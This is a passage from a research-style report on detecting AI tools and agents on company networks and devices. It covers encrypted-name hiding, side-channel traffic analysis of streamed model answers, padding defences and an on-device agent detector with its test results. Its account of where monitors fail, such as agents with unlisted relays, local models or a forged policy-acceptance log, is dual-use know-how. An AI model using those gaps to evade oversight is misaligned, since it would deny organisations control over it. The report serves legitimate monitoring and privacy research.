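Inspection fails when a device or program does not accept the substitute certificate. A personal phone will reject it unless the owner has installed the company's certificate. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificates and ignore the laptop's. Others use certificate pinning, accepting only certificates their maker has specified. The company then has to block the program or let it through uninspected. Telnet Networks, a Canadian reseller of monitoring equipment, says that pinning puts a growing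 share of application traffic out of reach, though it gives no figure. Even when decryption works, the monitoring software has to find the prompt within the traffic, and Microsoft's proxy can store prompts from only eleven named applications.

Decrypting traffic creates a new target for attackers, because anyone who takes over the proxy can read what the whole staff sends. Anyone who steals the private key for the company's certificate can impersonate any website to the laptops that trust that certificate. The proxy also replaces the browser in checking each real site's certificate, so careless checking may expose everyone behind the proxy to forged sites.

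Companies can limit these risks by decrypting selectively, for example by exempting traffic to banks and hospitals. The proxy must then identify the destination before it decrypts anything, usually from the SNI.

### Hiding the server's name

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became a published internet standard in March 2026 as RFC 9849, hides that name. It works as follows:

1. The company that runs the server publishes an encryption key in the DNS, usually in a type of record called HTTPS.
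2. The browser looks up this record for the site it wants and gets the key.
3. The browser writes two opening messages. The inner one contains the real name, and the browser encrypts it and places it inside the outer one. The outer message carries a harmless name that many sites share, which for Cloudflare's customers is cloudflare-ech.com.
4. The server decrypts the inner message with its private key and continues the connection. If it cannot, it answers the outer message, and the browser can try again with a newer key.

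An observer on the network sees the harmless name. ECH also hides other details in the opening message, such as the list of protocols the browser supports, but not the size and timing of later messages.

To use Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a browser first looks up a key in DNS under the site's name, so an unencrypted query reveals the name before ECH begins. Browsers can encrypt the query, but the resolver's operator still receives the name. The destination address also remains visible. Rescorla and colleagues therefore warn that ECH is "not in itself sufficient to protect the identity of the server". ECH hides a site among others on the same infrastructure, so a provider with its own address range gains little from it.

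Measuring ECH use is complicated because most ECH fields are dummies. When a browser has no key for a site, it often inserts random data in the same format, so that network equipment cannot block ECH without also blocking much ordinary traffic. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, looked for keys in the DNS and analysed Firefox's own usage data. Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano (2025), in *Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming*, recorded traffic at a university with about 35,000 students and counted only connections that used QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic. The security company Corrata, in *Is a new privacy protocol helping malicious actors more than internet users?*, studied business users and reported the lowest figure.

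| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajda and colleagues | 13.4 million domains | February 2025 | 8.2% published a key |
| Hajda and colleagues | Firefox connections per day | April–September 2025 | About 180 million genuine uses and 60 billion dummies |
| Hajda and colleagues | Firefox users | April–September 2025 | About 21% used ECH on a given day |
| Merlach and colleagues | 106 million QUIC connections | February 2025 | 59% had an ECH field; 1.96% of those to Cloudflare were genuine |
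| Corrata | Business users' TLS connections | By May 2025 | Under 0.01% used ECH |

These results are compatible because a person who opens hundreds of connections a day counts as a daily user if just one of them is to a site with ECH. Only about 0.3 per cent of the ECH fields that Firefox sent were genuine.

Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 per cent of the domains with ECH keys in Hajda and colleagues' scan. A later study, *Towards a Complete View of Encrypted Client Hello Deployments*, found that Meta's servers also support ECH but do not publish their keys in the DNS, so earlier scans had missed them. In November 2025, *Measuring and Understanding ECH Deployment*, from the internet censorship measurement group OONI, still described Cloudflare as the main deployment and perhaps the only one.

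All the figures in the table predate the final standard, and none of the studies counted AI services separately. But Cloudflare turns ECH on by default for customers on its free plan, so a small new AI tool may be more likely than ChatGPT to have its name hidden. It is also more likely to be missing from a catalogue.

A network may still see the name of a site that uses ECH. Hajda and colleagues had Firefox load 150,778 sites that published ECH keys. The first connection protected the site's name 97 per cent of the time. But for 8.9 per cent of the sites, at least one connection to the same domain lacked full protection, often because a related address, such as one beginning with "www" or "api", did not use ECH.

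### How managed networks respond

A company that controls its laptops can largely avoid ECH, and Campling and colleagues list several ways to do so. The company can turn ECH off in the browser's settings, or make every device use a company resolver that removes ECH keys from its answers. The browser then sends an ordinary opening message with the site's name in plain text. The company can also set up each laptop to send its requests through a proxy, which needs each request's destination to pass it on.

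These methods do not cover visitors' phones, malicious software, or programs with built-in ECH that administrators cannot turn off. Removing keys from the DNS also fails if a program already contains the key, which the standard allows.

The privacy case for ECH is that an internet provider can learn something private about a household from a name alone, such as that of an addiction app. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the opening message as the one leak left after years of work to encrypt web traffic. Governments can also use the name for censorship. Hajda and colleagues cite research showing that Russia blocks connections carrying Cloudflare's shared name, while China and Iran appear to target encrypted DNS instead.

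Campling and colleagues accept that some people benefit from ECH, but object that a browser may turn it on without the device owner's knowledge, whereas people usually choose to use a VPN. Two of them work for Broadcom, which sells network security products. Schools in some countries must filter what pupils can reach, and the SNI lets them do this on pupils' own devices without decrypting anything. Small firms may not be able to afford other methods. Campling and colleagues also warn that a proxy that can no longer identify connections to banks or hospitals may decrypt more of them, which would leave users with less privacy.

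Corrata goes further and argues that banks will have to decrypt all their internet traffic to comply with regulations if ECH blocks their filtering tools. That seems too strong for laptops where the bank can turn ECH off. Corrata also classifies 17 per cent of sites with ECH as risky. To show that ECH attracts criminals, it would need to compare sites that have ECH with similar sites that don't, especially since Cloudflare turned ECH on for many customers who hadn't asked for it.

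The operators' objections are strongest for schools and other networks with many devices the operator does not manage. The insurer has a much smaller problem with its own laptops. Internet providers have a stronger case where the law requires them to block certain sites.

### Agents on the network

Even when every name is in plain text, network discovery works less well for agents than for chatbots. Suppose the insurer has approved a claims program that uses OpenAI's API, and a developer on the same network writes an unapproved script that also uses it. Both programs connect to the same name. Canale and Soulis point out that the network does not show which program opened a connection, so identifying the script requires information from the device.

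If the developer takes the laptop home, its traffic goes through the home router, not the office firewall. The insurer can install software that sends the traffic through its proxy wherever the laptop is. Microsoft also collects discovery data directly from enrolled computers and phones. Both methods require the insurer to manage the device, so they would not help with a contractor's own laptop.

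An agent that uses a local model sends no prompts over the network. The insurer might notice the model being downloaded, and Canale and Soulis's list includes two download sites for this purpose. But people also visit one of them, Hugging Face, for other reasons, and somebody could copy a model from a USB stick instead.

When a device connects to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, the catalogue can identify the aggregator but not which of its hundreds of models is being used. A relay is harder to find because its owner can run it under any name. Large cloud companies give customers their own subdomains, which a catalogue of complete names would miss, so the software has to match the end of the name instead.

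For now, ECH may hide home-made agents less often than it hides browsers. Hajda and colleagues found that OpenSSL, the encryption library that Python scripts commonly use, still lacked ECH support in early 2026. Network monitors will lose this advantage as encryption libraries add ECH.

### Counting AI across a population

Text exchanges with AI models produce so little traffic that an internet provider or government would find it hard to measure adoption from total traffic, without looking at individuals. In *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source*, Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 school mathematics questions to each of several models. A question and its answer took 7,593 bytes on average, similar to email or web browsing. A billion such exchanges would come to about 7.6 terabytes, as much as about 2,500 people would use watching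 high-definition video for an hour, assuming three gigabytes each.

Images and agents make traffic volume harder to interpret. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 10,000 recorded sessions with several AI services. Sessions with images moved far more data than those with text alone, so one person generating pictures could produce more traffic than a department drafting letters. In a coding test, a single human request led to 24 prompts over 15 minutes. Treating each prompt as a separate person would exaggerate adoption, but a count of users alone would not show how much work that person had given to AI.

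The direction of traffic is no better as a sign of AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite an industry estimate that 74 per cent of AI traffic flows towards the user. In their recordings, the share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the task and the stage of the exchange. Uploading a photograph to get a short description, for example, produces nearly the opposite pattern to typing a description to get an image.

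DNS lookups show which services people use but not how many people use them. Merlach and colleagues recorded 879 million queries from their university's resolver in a month, but could not link any to a user because the resolver made the queries on everyone's behalf. The resolver also answered some requests from its cache without sending a query, so those requests were not counted.

These statistics are better at showing change. If lookups for one AI service double over a year on a network with the same number of users, probably more people are using it or the same people are using it more often. A change in how long computers remember the address could cause a similar rise, so an analyst would need to rule that out. The trend would not show what people use the service for.

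Traffic statistics will also miss much of the AI inside other products. When the insurer's claims system sends a customer's claim to a model, the traffic runs between data centres. The customer's internet provider sees only a visit to the insurer's website, so a national count based on households' visits to chatbots would leave that customer out.

### Measuring what discovery misses

A security vendor estimates that companies see about a third of their AI, but this estimate does not measure how much of the rest name-based discovery misses. To measure that, researchers could run discovery on several companies' network logs for a month and record AI use on the same employees' laptops, with their knowledge. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record connections, name lookups and the programs responsible for them. Canale and Soulis describe this kind of logging but have not evaluated it. The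 study would also need a check for local models, which might run without any name lookups.

They would then count each combination of laptop, AI service and week. If the laptops' records contained 500 such combinations and the network report contained 300 of them, discovery would have missed 40 per cent. The researchers should separate the missed cases by cause, because detecting unlisted websites requires a better catalogue, while detecting use at home requires software on the laptop. They should also report results for agents and browsers separately, since a high detection rate for chatbots could hide a low one for agents.

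The laptop records would also miss some AI use. If researchers identified AI services with the same catalogue, both methods would miss any relay not listed in it, and the 40 per cent would be too low. They could estimate this error by asking some volunteers to use unlisted relays and local models at known times, then checking how many of those uses each method found.

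## What encrypted traffic gives away

A catalogue of names cannot identify an unlisted relay, but the relay's traffic still has observable patterns. Anyone on the path can record the size, direction and timing of each encrypted message. Traffic analysis means inferring from these records what the messages carry. Even Encrypted Client Hello leaves the sizes and timings visible. In laboratory tests, researchers have used them to work out which model answered, which agent a person was using and what a conversation was about.

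### Why a streamed answer leaks

A language model generates its answer one token at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending text as the model produces it so that the user can start reading right away. The answer therefore crosses the network as a long series of small messages.

TLS hides what those messages contain but not how long they are. The encryption methods in common use add a fixed number of bytes:

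size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Suppose a model tells the claims handler "Yes, the claim is valid", and the server sends each token separately with 100 bytes of other data. If the space before a word counts as part of the token, an observer records messages of 103, 101, 104, 106, 103 and 106 bytes. Subtracting 100 from each gives the length of every token, including the comma. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) attributes the leak to the combination of encryption and streaming, not to a flaw in the encryption itself.

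Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths, so in 2024 Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to propose likely sentences for a given sequence. According to Canale and Soulis, Weiss's team reconstructed 27 per cent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

The timing of the messages also reveals information. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. Predictable text passes the check and arrives in quick bursts, while less predictable text arrives more slowly. Researchers quoted in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With the model's randomness set low, their accuracy was above 75 per cent for each of four versions of speculative decoding. With more randomness, accuracy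 for one version fell to 24 per cent, still well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

McDonald and Bar Or cite research that used even the total time to infer the target language of a translation. This was possible because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

### Recognising one topic

Reconstructing sentences becomes much harder when a service sends several tokens together, since the observer learns only their combined length. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to do this.

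They generated 100 phrasings of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent each model up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. Random extra spaces made every prompt slightly different, so that a service could not reuse a stored answer. The researchers recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses. They trained the classifiers on 80 of the phrasings and tested them on the other 20, repeating this five times with a different selection each time.

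Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags more readily has higher recall but usually lower precision. The area under the curve averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 100 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 46 per cent in this experiment, because 10,000 of the 21,716 conversations were about money laundering.

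McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored over 98 per cent, but their detailed results show 13 models at 98 per cent or more and 17 above 97 per cent. The discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion. Message sizes carried most of the information. With timing alone, the best result for any model was about 85 per cent.

The leak also depended on which company ran the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 98.6 per cent when OpenAI ran it and 93.4 per cent when Microsoft did. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent, and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78 per cent.

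The researchers think a determined observer could do better. They collected 121,111 conversations with one model and found that their classifiers kept improving with more training data. An observer could also combine several conversations from the same person, which the researchers did not test.

But the task was easier than real surveillance in one respect. A random sample of Quora questions contains few about subjects close to money laundering, such as whether tax evasion is a crime. Answers to those questions may have a similar length and structure to answers about money laundering, so a classifier could confuse them. The experiment also covered only one sensitive topic, and others may be harder to recognise.

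### Identifying models, tasks and agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals which model is answering in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models, for 60,000 interactions in total. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the ten models), compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

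The most useful clue was the size and timing of bursts, which are unbroken runs of messages in one direction. Burst measurements alone gave 94 per cent accuracy in a related test. The size of the smallest burst in a response hardly varied for a given model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. This suggests that the classifier partly recognised how the server packaged each model's output. For example, if the server put the model's name in every message, a longer name alone would make the messages larger. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole serving system.

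They also tried to sort prompts into six categories, including summarising, coding and mathematics. Their headline figure is 76.7 per cent. In the stricter test that they describe in detail, the classifier used only the response traffic and was tested on prompts it had not been trained on. It scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. It most often confused coding with mathematics, probably because both produce answers with many steps.

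In a further experiment, teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including fixing software bugs and analysing contracts. The researchers report that they identified the task from the teams' encrypted traffic with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy, although their detailed results show 85 to 86 per cent. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 67 to 78 per cent, depending on how the team was organised. When the researchers trained the classifier on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

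None of these figures measures performance on an open network. The researchers ran small, downloaded models on their own server, and the agents' traffic never left the machine. The classifier was also limited to a fixed list of models, and a classifier trained on ten models will label a conversation with an eleventh as one of those ten. The researchers also assumed that an observer could tell where each interaction began and ended, which is harder when a browser has many connections open.

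Small changes reduced accuracy even in these conditions. Adding instructions around each prompt without changing the task reduced accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. Changing the model's randomness setting lowered it to between 75 and 89 per cent. Doubling the list to twenty models left accuracy at 92 per cent.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies a real commercial service. It presents AgentPrint, a system designed to identify which of 50 popular GPTs a person is using. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users have customised with instructions and tools. The tools leave distinctive patterns in the traffic. For instance, an image generator sends a little text, pauses while it makes the image, then sends a large burst of data.

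AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 using every connection the browser made, including those to other companies' sites. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. With OpenAI's traffic alone, the score was 0.824.

Zhang and colleagues then added GPTs that were not on the list of 50, and the score with all connections fell only slightly, to 0.848. But the data contained 428 recordings of unlisted GPTs, compared with 7,311 of listed ones. A real observer would see far more unlisted traffic, because users had created more than 755,000 GPTs by October 2024 and many people use ChatGPT without any of them. The researchers also left out GPTs with no special abilities and discarded very short text conversations, both of which would have been harder to identify.

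They also claim that a list of the agents someone uses reveals their type of occupation. In a survey, 49 people chose the agents they would use at work, and the system's top three guesses included the correct occupation type 69 per cent of the time. However, 33 of the 49 were in just three categories (managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers). Always guessing those three would have been right 67 per cent of the time, so the survey is weak evidence for the claim.

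Agents that run on a laptop and browse the web may reveal more, because they contact websites directly. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes an attack that infers a user's prompt from the names of the sites an agent visits, provided the user is not using a virtual private network.

### Finding something rare

Like the detector of people seeking help with a weapon, a traffic classifier looking for something rare may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a government agency wants to find conversations about a forbidden topic, and one conversation in 10,000 is about it. Let π be that share, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Then:

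precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If the agency monitors ten million conversations, 1,000 of them will be about the topic. A classifier with 10 per cent recall finds 100 of those, whatever its false-positive rate. The number of innocent conversations it flags varies enormously:

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 10,000 | 1% |
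| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or project that if one conversation in 10,000 were on a target subject, an eavesdropper could find 20 per cent of those conversations with no false positives, for 17 of the models they tested. Microsoft's announcement of the same name (2025) concludes that a government or internet provider could reliably identify people asking about particular subjects.

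The 100 per cent precision means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but it does not show that the classifier would raise none among ten million conversations. The researchers had at most 11,716 background questions per model. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 1 in 3,900. With a rate near that limit, precision at 20 per cent recall could be as low as 7 per cent.

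A single false alarm can greatly change the projected precision. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision is 100 per cent at 20 per cent recall but only 10.5 per cent at 50 per cent recall. The formula gives 10.5 per cent for one false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, which is a fifth of 11,716 and probably the number the researchers had kept for testing. Both the paper and the announcement warn that the precision figures are projections. To show that a classifier raises a false alarm less than once in a million background conversations, researchers would need to test it on about three million of them without a false alarm.

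Tests on live networks are possible. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a trial on a university's internet connection, in which a method for identifying anonymised traffic kept precision above 93 per cent with 1,000 other items for each target. That trial did not concern AI. At the same error rates, 93 per cent precision would fall to about 57 per cent with 10,000 other items for each target.

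### Padding, batching and decoys

Providers can make the traffic less informative. McDonald and Bar Or tested three ways to do this and reported results for GPT-4o-mini, on which all three worked less well than on most models.

- **Random padding** adds meaningless text of varying length to each message. It reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent.
- **Batching** sends several tokens together. Groups of five reduced the score from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent.
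- **Packet injection** mixes decoy messages with the real ones. It reduced the score from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

A fall of four or five points can matter, because the score averages over all levels of recall. Someone looking for a rare topic needs a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, and a few extra false alarms can make it useless. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, though they say better ones may appear.

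For most of the other models the researchers tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk, but they simulated this batching by merging recorded messages. Results were less reassuring for services that actually batch tokens. The attack still scored 99 per cent against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about four tokens at a time, and 84 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18. The researchers suspect that providers adopted batching for efficiency, not privacy.

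Cloudflare added random padding to its AI products in March 2024, after the work by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections that August, followed by Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. The Whisper Leak measurements, except for the tests of the defences, predate these changes, so they do not show how well the attack works now. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

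OpenAI adds the random characters by default for developers who stream its models' answers into their own products. A developer who trusts the network can turn them off to save bandwidth. Someone using such a product would have no easy way to tell whether the developer had turned them off.

Later papers disagree about how well the defences work, partly because they consider different attacks. *SkillWatermark* concludes that padding and batching have made the original reconstruction from token lengths ineffective. It also says that Whisper Leak and AgentPrint work only when the observer's training data contain the kind of prompt the user sends. *NetEcho* (2025) found limitations in existing defences and claims to recover whole conversations. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, it does so by sending a service many prompts in advance and matching the user's traffic to the results. *NetEcho*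 recommends building padding into streaming protocols so that protection does not depend on each provider adding it.

*SkillWatermark* gets around the training problem in another way, by using prompt instructions to change an agent's behaviour so that its traffic carries a deliberate signal. This requires influence over the agent's instructions, whereas the other attacks require only observing network traffic.

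### Whether it can serve governance

An employer rarely has a good reason to guess a prompt's topic from its traffic. If the insurer may lawfully examine what the claims handler writes, it can read the exact words through its proxy or software on the laptop. If the law forbids this, inferring the topic would largely defeat the purpose of the restriction. The provider has no need to guess because it already has the text. Traffic analysis is most useful to someone who can see the network but doesn't have the cooperation of the user or the provider, such as an internet provider, an intelligence agency or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi.

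The same technique is easy to use for surveillance because whoever runs the classifier can retrain it for a new subject, just as a provider can change its filter. Microsoft warns that oppressive governments could use it to find people discussing protests, banned material, elections or journalism. Legal limits could restrict its use by police, but they would do little to stop a government that ignores them.

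Canale and Soulis point out that traffic analysis needs equipment on the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider. It produces a probability and doesn't identify the program or user. An employer could match the connection to a laptop, and an internet provider could match it to a household, but neither would know for certain who was typing. Like name-based discovery, traffic analysis misses local models and laptops used on other networks.

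The classifier would need retraining for as long as the monitoring continued. A provider can replace a model, change how its server groups tokens or add padding without telling anyone, and the classifier may then fail unnoticed. A regulator that relied on this method would also have an interest in leaving the leak unfixed, because the padding that protects a patient from eavesdropping would make the regulator's data worse.

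Counting common activities is a more promising use than catching rare ones. If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can correct its totals without trusting any single result:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In Pouryousef and colleagues' test, the classifier recognised about 53 per cent of coding prompts and wrongly labelled about 8 per cent of the others as coding. If it labelled 30 per cent of a company's prompts as coding, the share corrected for these errors would be (0.30 − 0.08)/(0.53 − 0.08), or about 49 per cent. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the company as in the laboratory. An office that did a lot of mathematics would produce more false coding labels, which would make the estimate too high. A survey or totals from the provider would often be easier to obtain and less intrusive.

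An organisation could also use traffic to find agents without trying to learn what they are doing. JA3 and JA4 fingerprints, which need no record of the conversation, are computed from the way a program opens a TLS connection and can help distinguish a Python script from a browser. Canale and Soulis note that these fingerprints identify the software library that made the connection. Many harmless programs use the same library, so a fingerprint would not prove that a script is an AI agent. But a fingerprint combined with the timing of later messages might show that a machine is exchanging text with a language model through an unlisted relay.

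### A test that would settle its value

Nobody appears to have published a test of this on a working office network. Researchers could adapt the study proposed for name-based discovery. With employees' consent, they would record the size and timing of encrypted messages and use a classifier to find AI agents among the other traffic, including video calls, software updates and web browsing. They would again check the results against the same employees' laptops.

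The researchers should train the classifier on some organisations and test it on others at least a few months later, setting the threshold for flagging in advance. This would show whether it still works with new models, new users and changes in how providers send their answers. They should also include agents and relays absent from the training data, and report results separately for services that use padding.

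The sample of background traffic would also have to be large. If 10,000 people each produced 30 background sessions a day, collecting three million sessions would take ten working days. If none of those sessions caused a false alarm, that would support a false-positive rate below one in a million. The researchers should also report the number of false alarms per week, because a security team has to investigate each one and cannot use a system that produces a thousand a week if it only has time for ten.

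Finally, the researchers should compare traffic analysis with a cheaper method by running an ordinary catalogue of AI services on the same network and counting the agents that only traffic analysis found. If traffic analysis found many that the catalogue missed, and most of its alarms were correct, a company might accept the cost of recording traffic and retraining the classifier. If the catalogue had already found nearly all the agents, the company would be better off keeping the catalogue up to date.

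## What a device can see

Windows keeps a table of open internet connections and the program behind each one. It also tracks which programs started which others. Software on the device can read both records, which a network monitor doesn't have.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, their open-source program for Windows, around these records. They wanted it to find both known products and agents that developers write themselves, which a search for product names would miss. A developer at the insurer might install Claude Code, which has a known name and publisher, or write a few dozen lines of Python code that send claims to a model and run the commands it returns.

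### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis identify six kinds of evidence, which they call layers, that an agent can leave on a Windows machine. They recorded this evidence for Claude Code on a computer in daily use, and for a short Python script that imitated an agent by repeatedly contacting Anthropic's API and sending commands to a shell.

| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made script |
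|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, location, publisher's signature | claude.exe, in its usual folder | Nothing specific, only python.exe |
| Runtime structure | What the program has started, and what started it | Two kinds of shell | One shell |
| Network | Open connections and the services at the other end | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Installation | Installed programs, editor extensions, packages | Editor extension, package, launcher | Nothing |
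| Configuration | Settings, MCP servers, addresses of models | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Signs that the program ran earlier | Recent change to its project history | Nothing |

The script runs inside python.exe, the program that runs any Python script. Windows may record that python.exe ran at 10.15, but it would record the same thing if the developer had run a script to rename photographs.

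Claude Code leaves installation records, settings and history on the laptop, so a security team could find it even when nobody is using it. The team can find the home-made script only while it is running, when the connection shows that it uses a model and the shell shows that it acts on the machine. If the script closes the connection, the team can no longer link it to AI.

Most agents fall between these extremes, and no single layer covers every kind. An assistant built as a code editor extension runs inside the editor's process, but the editor keeps a record of the extension. Ollama, which runs models locally, needs no outside connection to answer a prompt, but it leaves downloaded models on the disk and waits for requests on a known port, a numbered channel through which other programs reach it.

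### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malicious programs by what they do. For example, a document editor that starts a shell is suspicious whatever its name. An agent also seems to behave distinctively, because it keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. A rule based on this pattern would not need a list of products or AI services.

Unfortunately, developers' ordinary tools do much the same. The program npm, which installs JavaScript packages, downloads them over an encrypted connection and may run each package's installation script in a shell.

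Canale and Soulis make a general argument from this difficulty. If the home-made script requested data from a public index of Python packages instead of Anthropic's API, and nothing else changed, it would be ordinary automation with the same processes, shell and pattern of connections. They call two such programs behavioural twins.

Let β(p) be everything observable about the behaviour of a program p, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Let ι(p) be the identities involved, including the name of the software and of the service it contacts. If a is an agent and b is its twin, then β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must therefore give both programs the same result:

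f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

If it flags both, the twin is a false alarm. If it flags neither, it has missed the agent.

Canale and Soulis themselves call this trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how closely ordinary programs resemble agents, and on which behaviour the detector measures. The research on encrypted traffic shows that a model's streamed answer arrives in a characteristic rhythm. An agent also tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. There is no reason for a package index to send data in that way. A detector that measured such timing might distinguish real agents from real automation without relying on the names of services, and Canale and Soulis leave this possibility open. Their argument works against rules based on the structure of processes and connections, but not against every rule based on behaviour.

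The insurer's security team wants to know whether it has approved an agent. Even perfect behavioural detection may not be enough, because an approved agent may behave exactly like an unapproved one. To distinguish them, the team needs to identify the software or the service.

### Joining identity to action

Agent Detector classes a program as a probable agent if it is using a known AI service and has started a shell or similar program. The service distinguishes the agent from its twin. The shell distinguishes it from a chat program that only displays text. Each scan works as follows:

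1. The detector lists the running programs, what they have started, and their open connections. The list of connections contains only numerical addresses.
2. It matches those addresses to AI services. A connection to one of Anthropic's published ranges is easy to identify. For most other services, the detector consults the DNS cache, where Windows keeps the answers to recent name lookups, and checks whether the name of an AI service recently led to that address.
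3. It checks whether each program that is using a model has also started a shell.
4. It adds evidence from installation records, settings and history, and grades each finding by how recently the tool was active and how certain the identification is.
5. If it finds an unapproved tool with at least medium confidence, it shows the user the company's notice.

A connection to Anthropic's address range is enough for medium confidence. If the connection is to an address that an AI service shares with other websites, the detector must also find a shell to reach that level.

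Separate rules cover agents that do not fit this pattern. To find local models, the detector looks for programs that use the usual ports or load libraries made for running models. It can also find an unknown relay if a setting on the laptop sends model requests to an unfamiliar address.

The detector ignores browser connections, which Canale and Soulis leave to the company's proxy, so it would miss the claims handler pasting a claim into ChatGPT's website.

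When a user accepts the notice, the detector logs which version of the policy text they accepted. The log entry does not prove that anyone read the text, because any program running under the user's account, including in principle the agent, could write the same entry.

### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that are not agents by themselves, and nine harmless workloads. They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times with an administrator's.

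The synthetic agents did no real work. Every few seconds, most of them contacted a real AI service with an invalid key, which the service refused, and sent a harmless command to a shell. The AI components were a program that loaded a library for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The harmless workloads included three behavioural twins and five routine developer tasks, such as installing packages or building a program.

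For comparison, the researchers ran three simpler detectors. One looked for the names of known AI programs. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted connection and had started a shell. The third applied the same rule to every program. The table counts a case as found or flagged if that was the result in most of the five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components found, of 3 |
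|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural rule for all programs | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary npm installation. They missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. On the first author's computer, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop.

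An AI coding agent was running the experiment, and in an early run Agent Detector correctly identified it as the program that had started an MCP server. That attribution did not suit the experiment, so the researchers changed how the test launched its programs.

The perfect score in the table overstates how well Agent Detector would do elsewhere. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. With administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time, because its scans kept running just after the agent closed its connection.

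Canale and Soulis had also used the same test to correct the program. An early version wrongly flagged a harmless workload that had inherited a setting for reaching a model. The next version missed all four agents whose providers share addresses with other websites. They first blamed a lack of administrator rights, but a run with those rights showed the same gap, and they traced it to how the program looked up names. These five cases show that the corrections work, but they no longer show how the program would handle a case that nobody had examined.

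The samples are also small. With 12 agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share detected runs from 74 to 100 per cent. If nine harmless workloads produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit holds only if the nine are typical of what people run at work, but the researchers picked them to test particular weaknesses.

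The score also depends on what counts as finding an agent. The researchers accepted any finding of medium confidence, even one showing only that a program was connected to a model. The program without tools, which was not an agent, produced that finding. Under a stricter standard that required both a model and a shell, Agent Detector would have found 10 of the 12.

### How long the evidence lasts

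In the main test, the detector scanned each agent within seconds of it starting. On a company's laptops it would scan once an hour, so much of the evidence may be gone before a scan runs.

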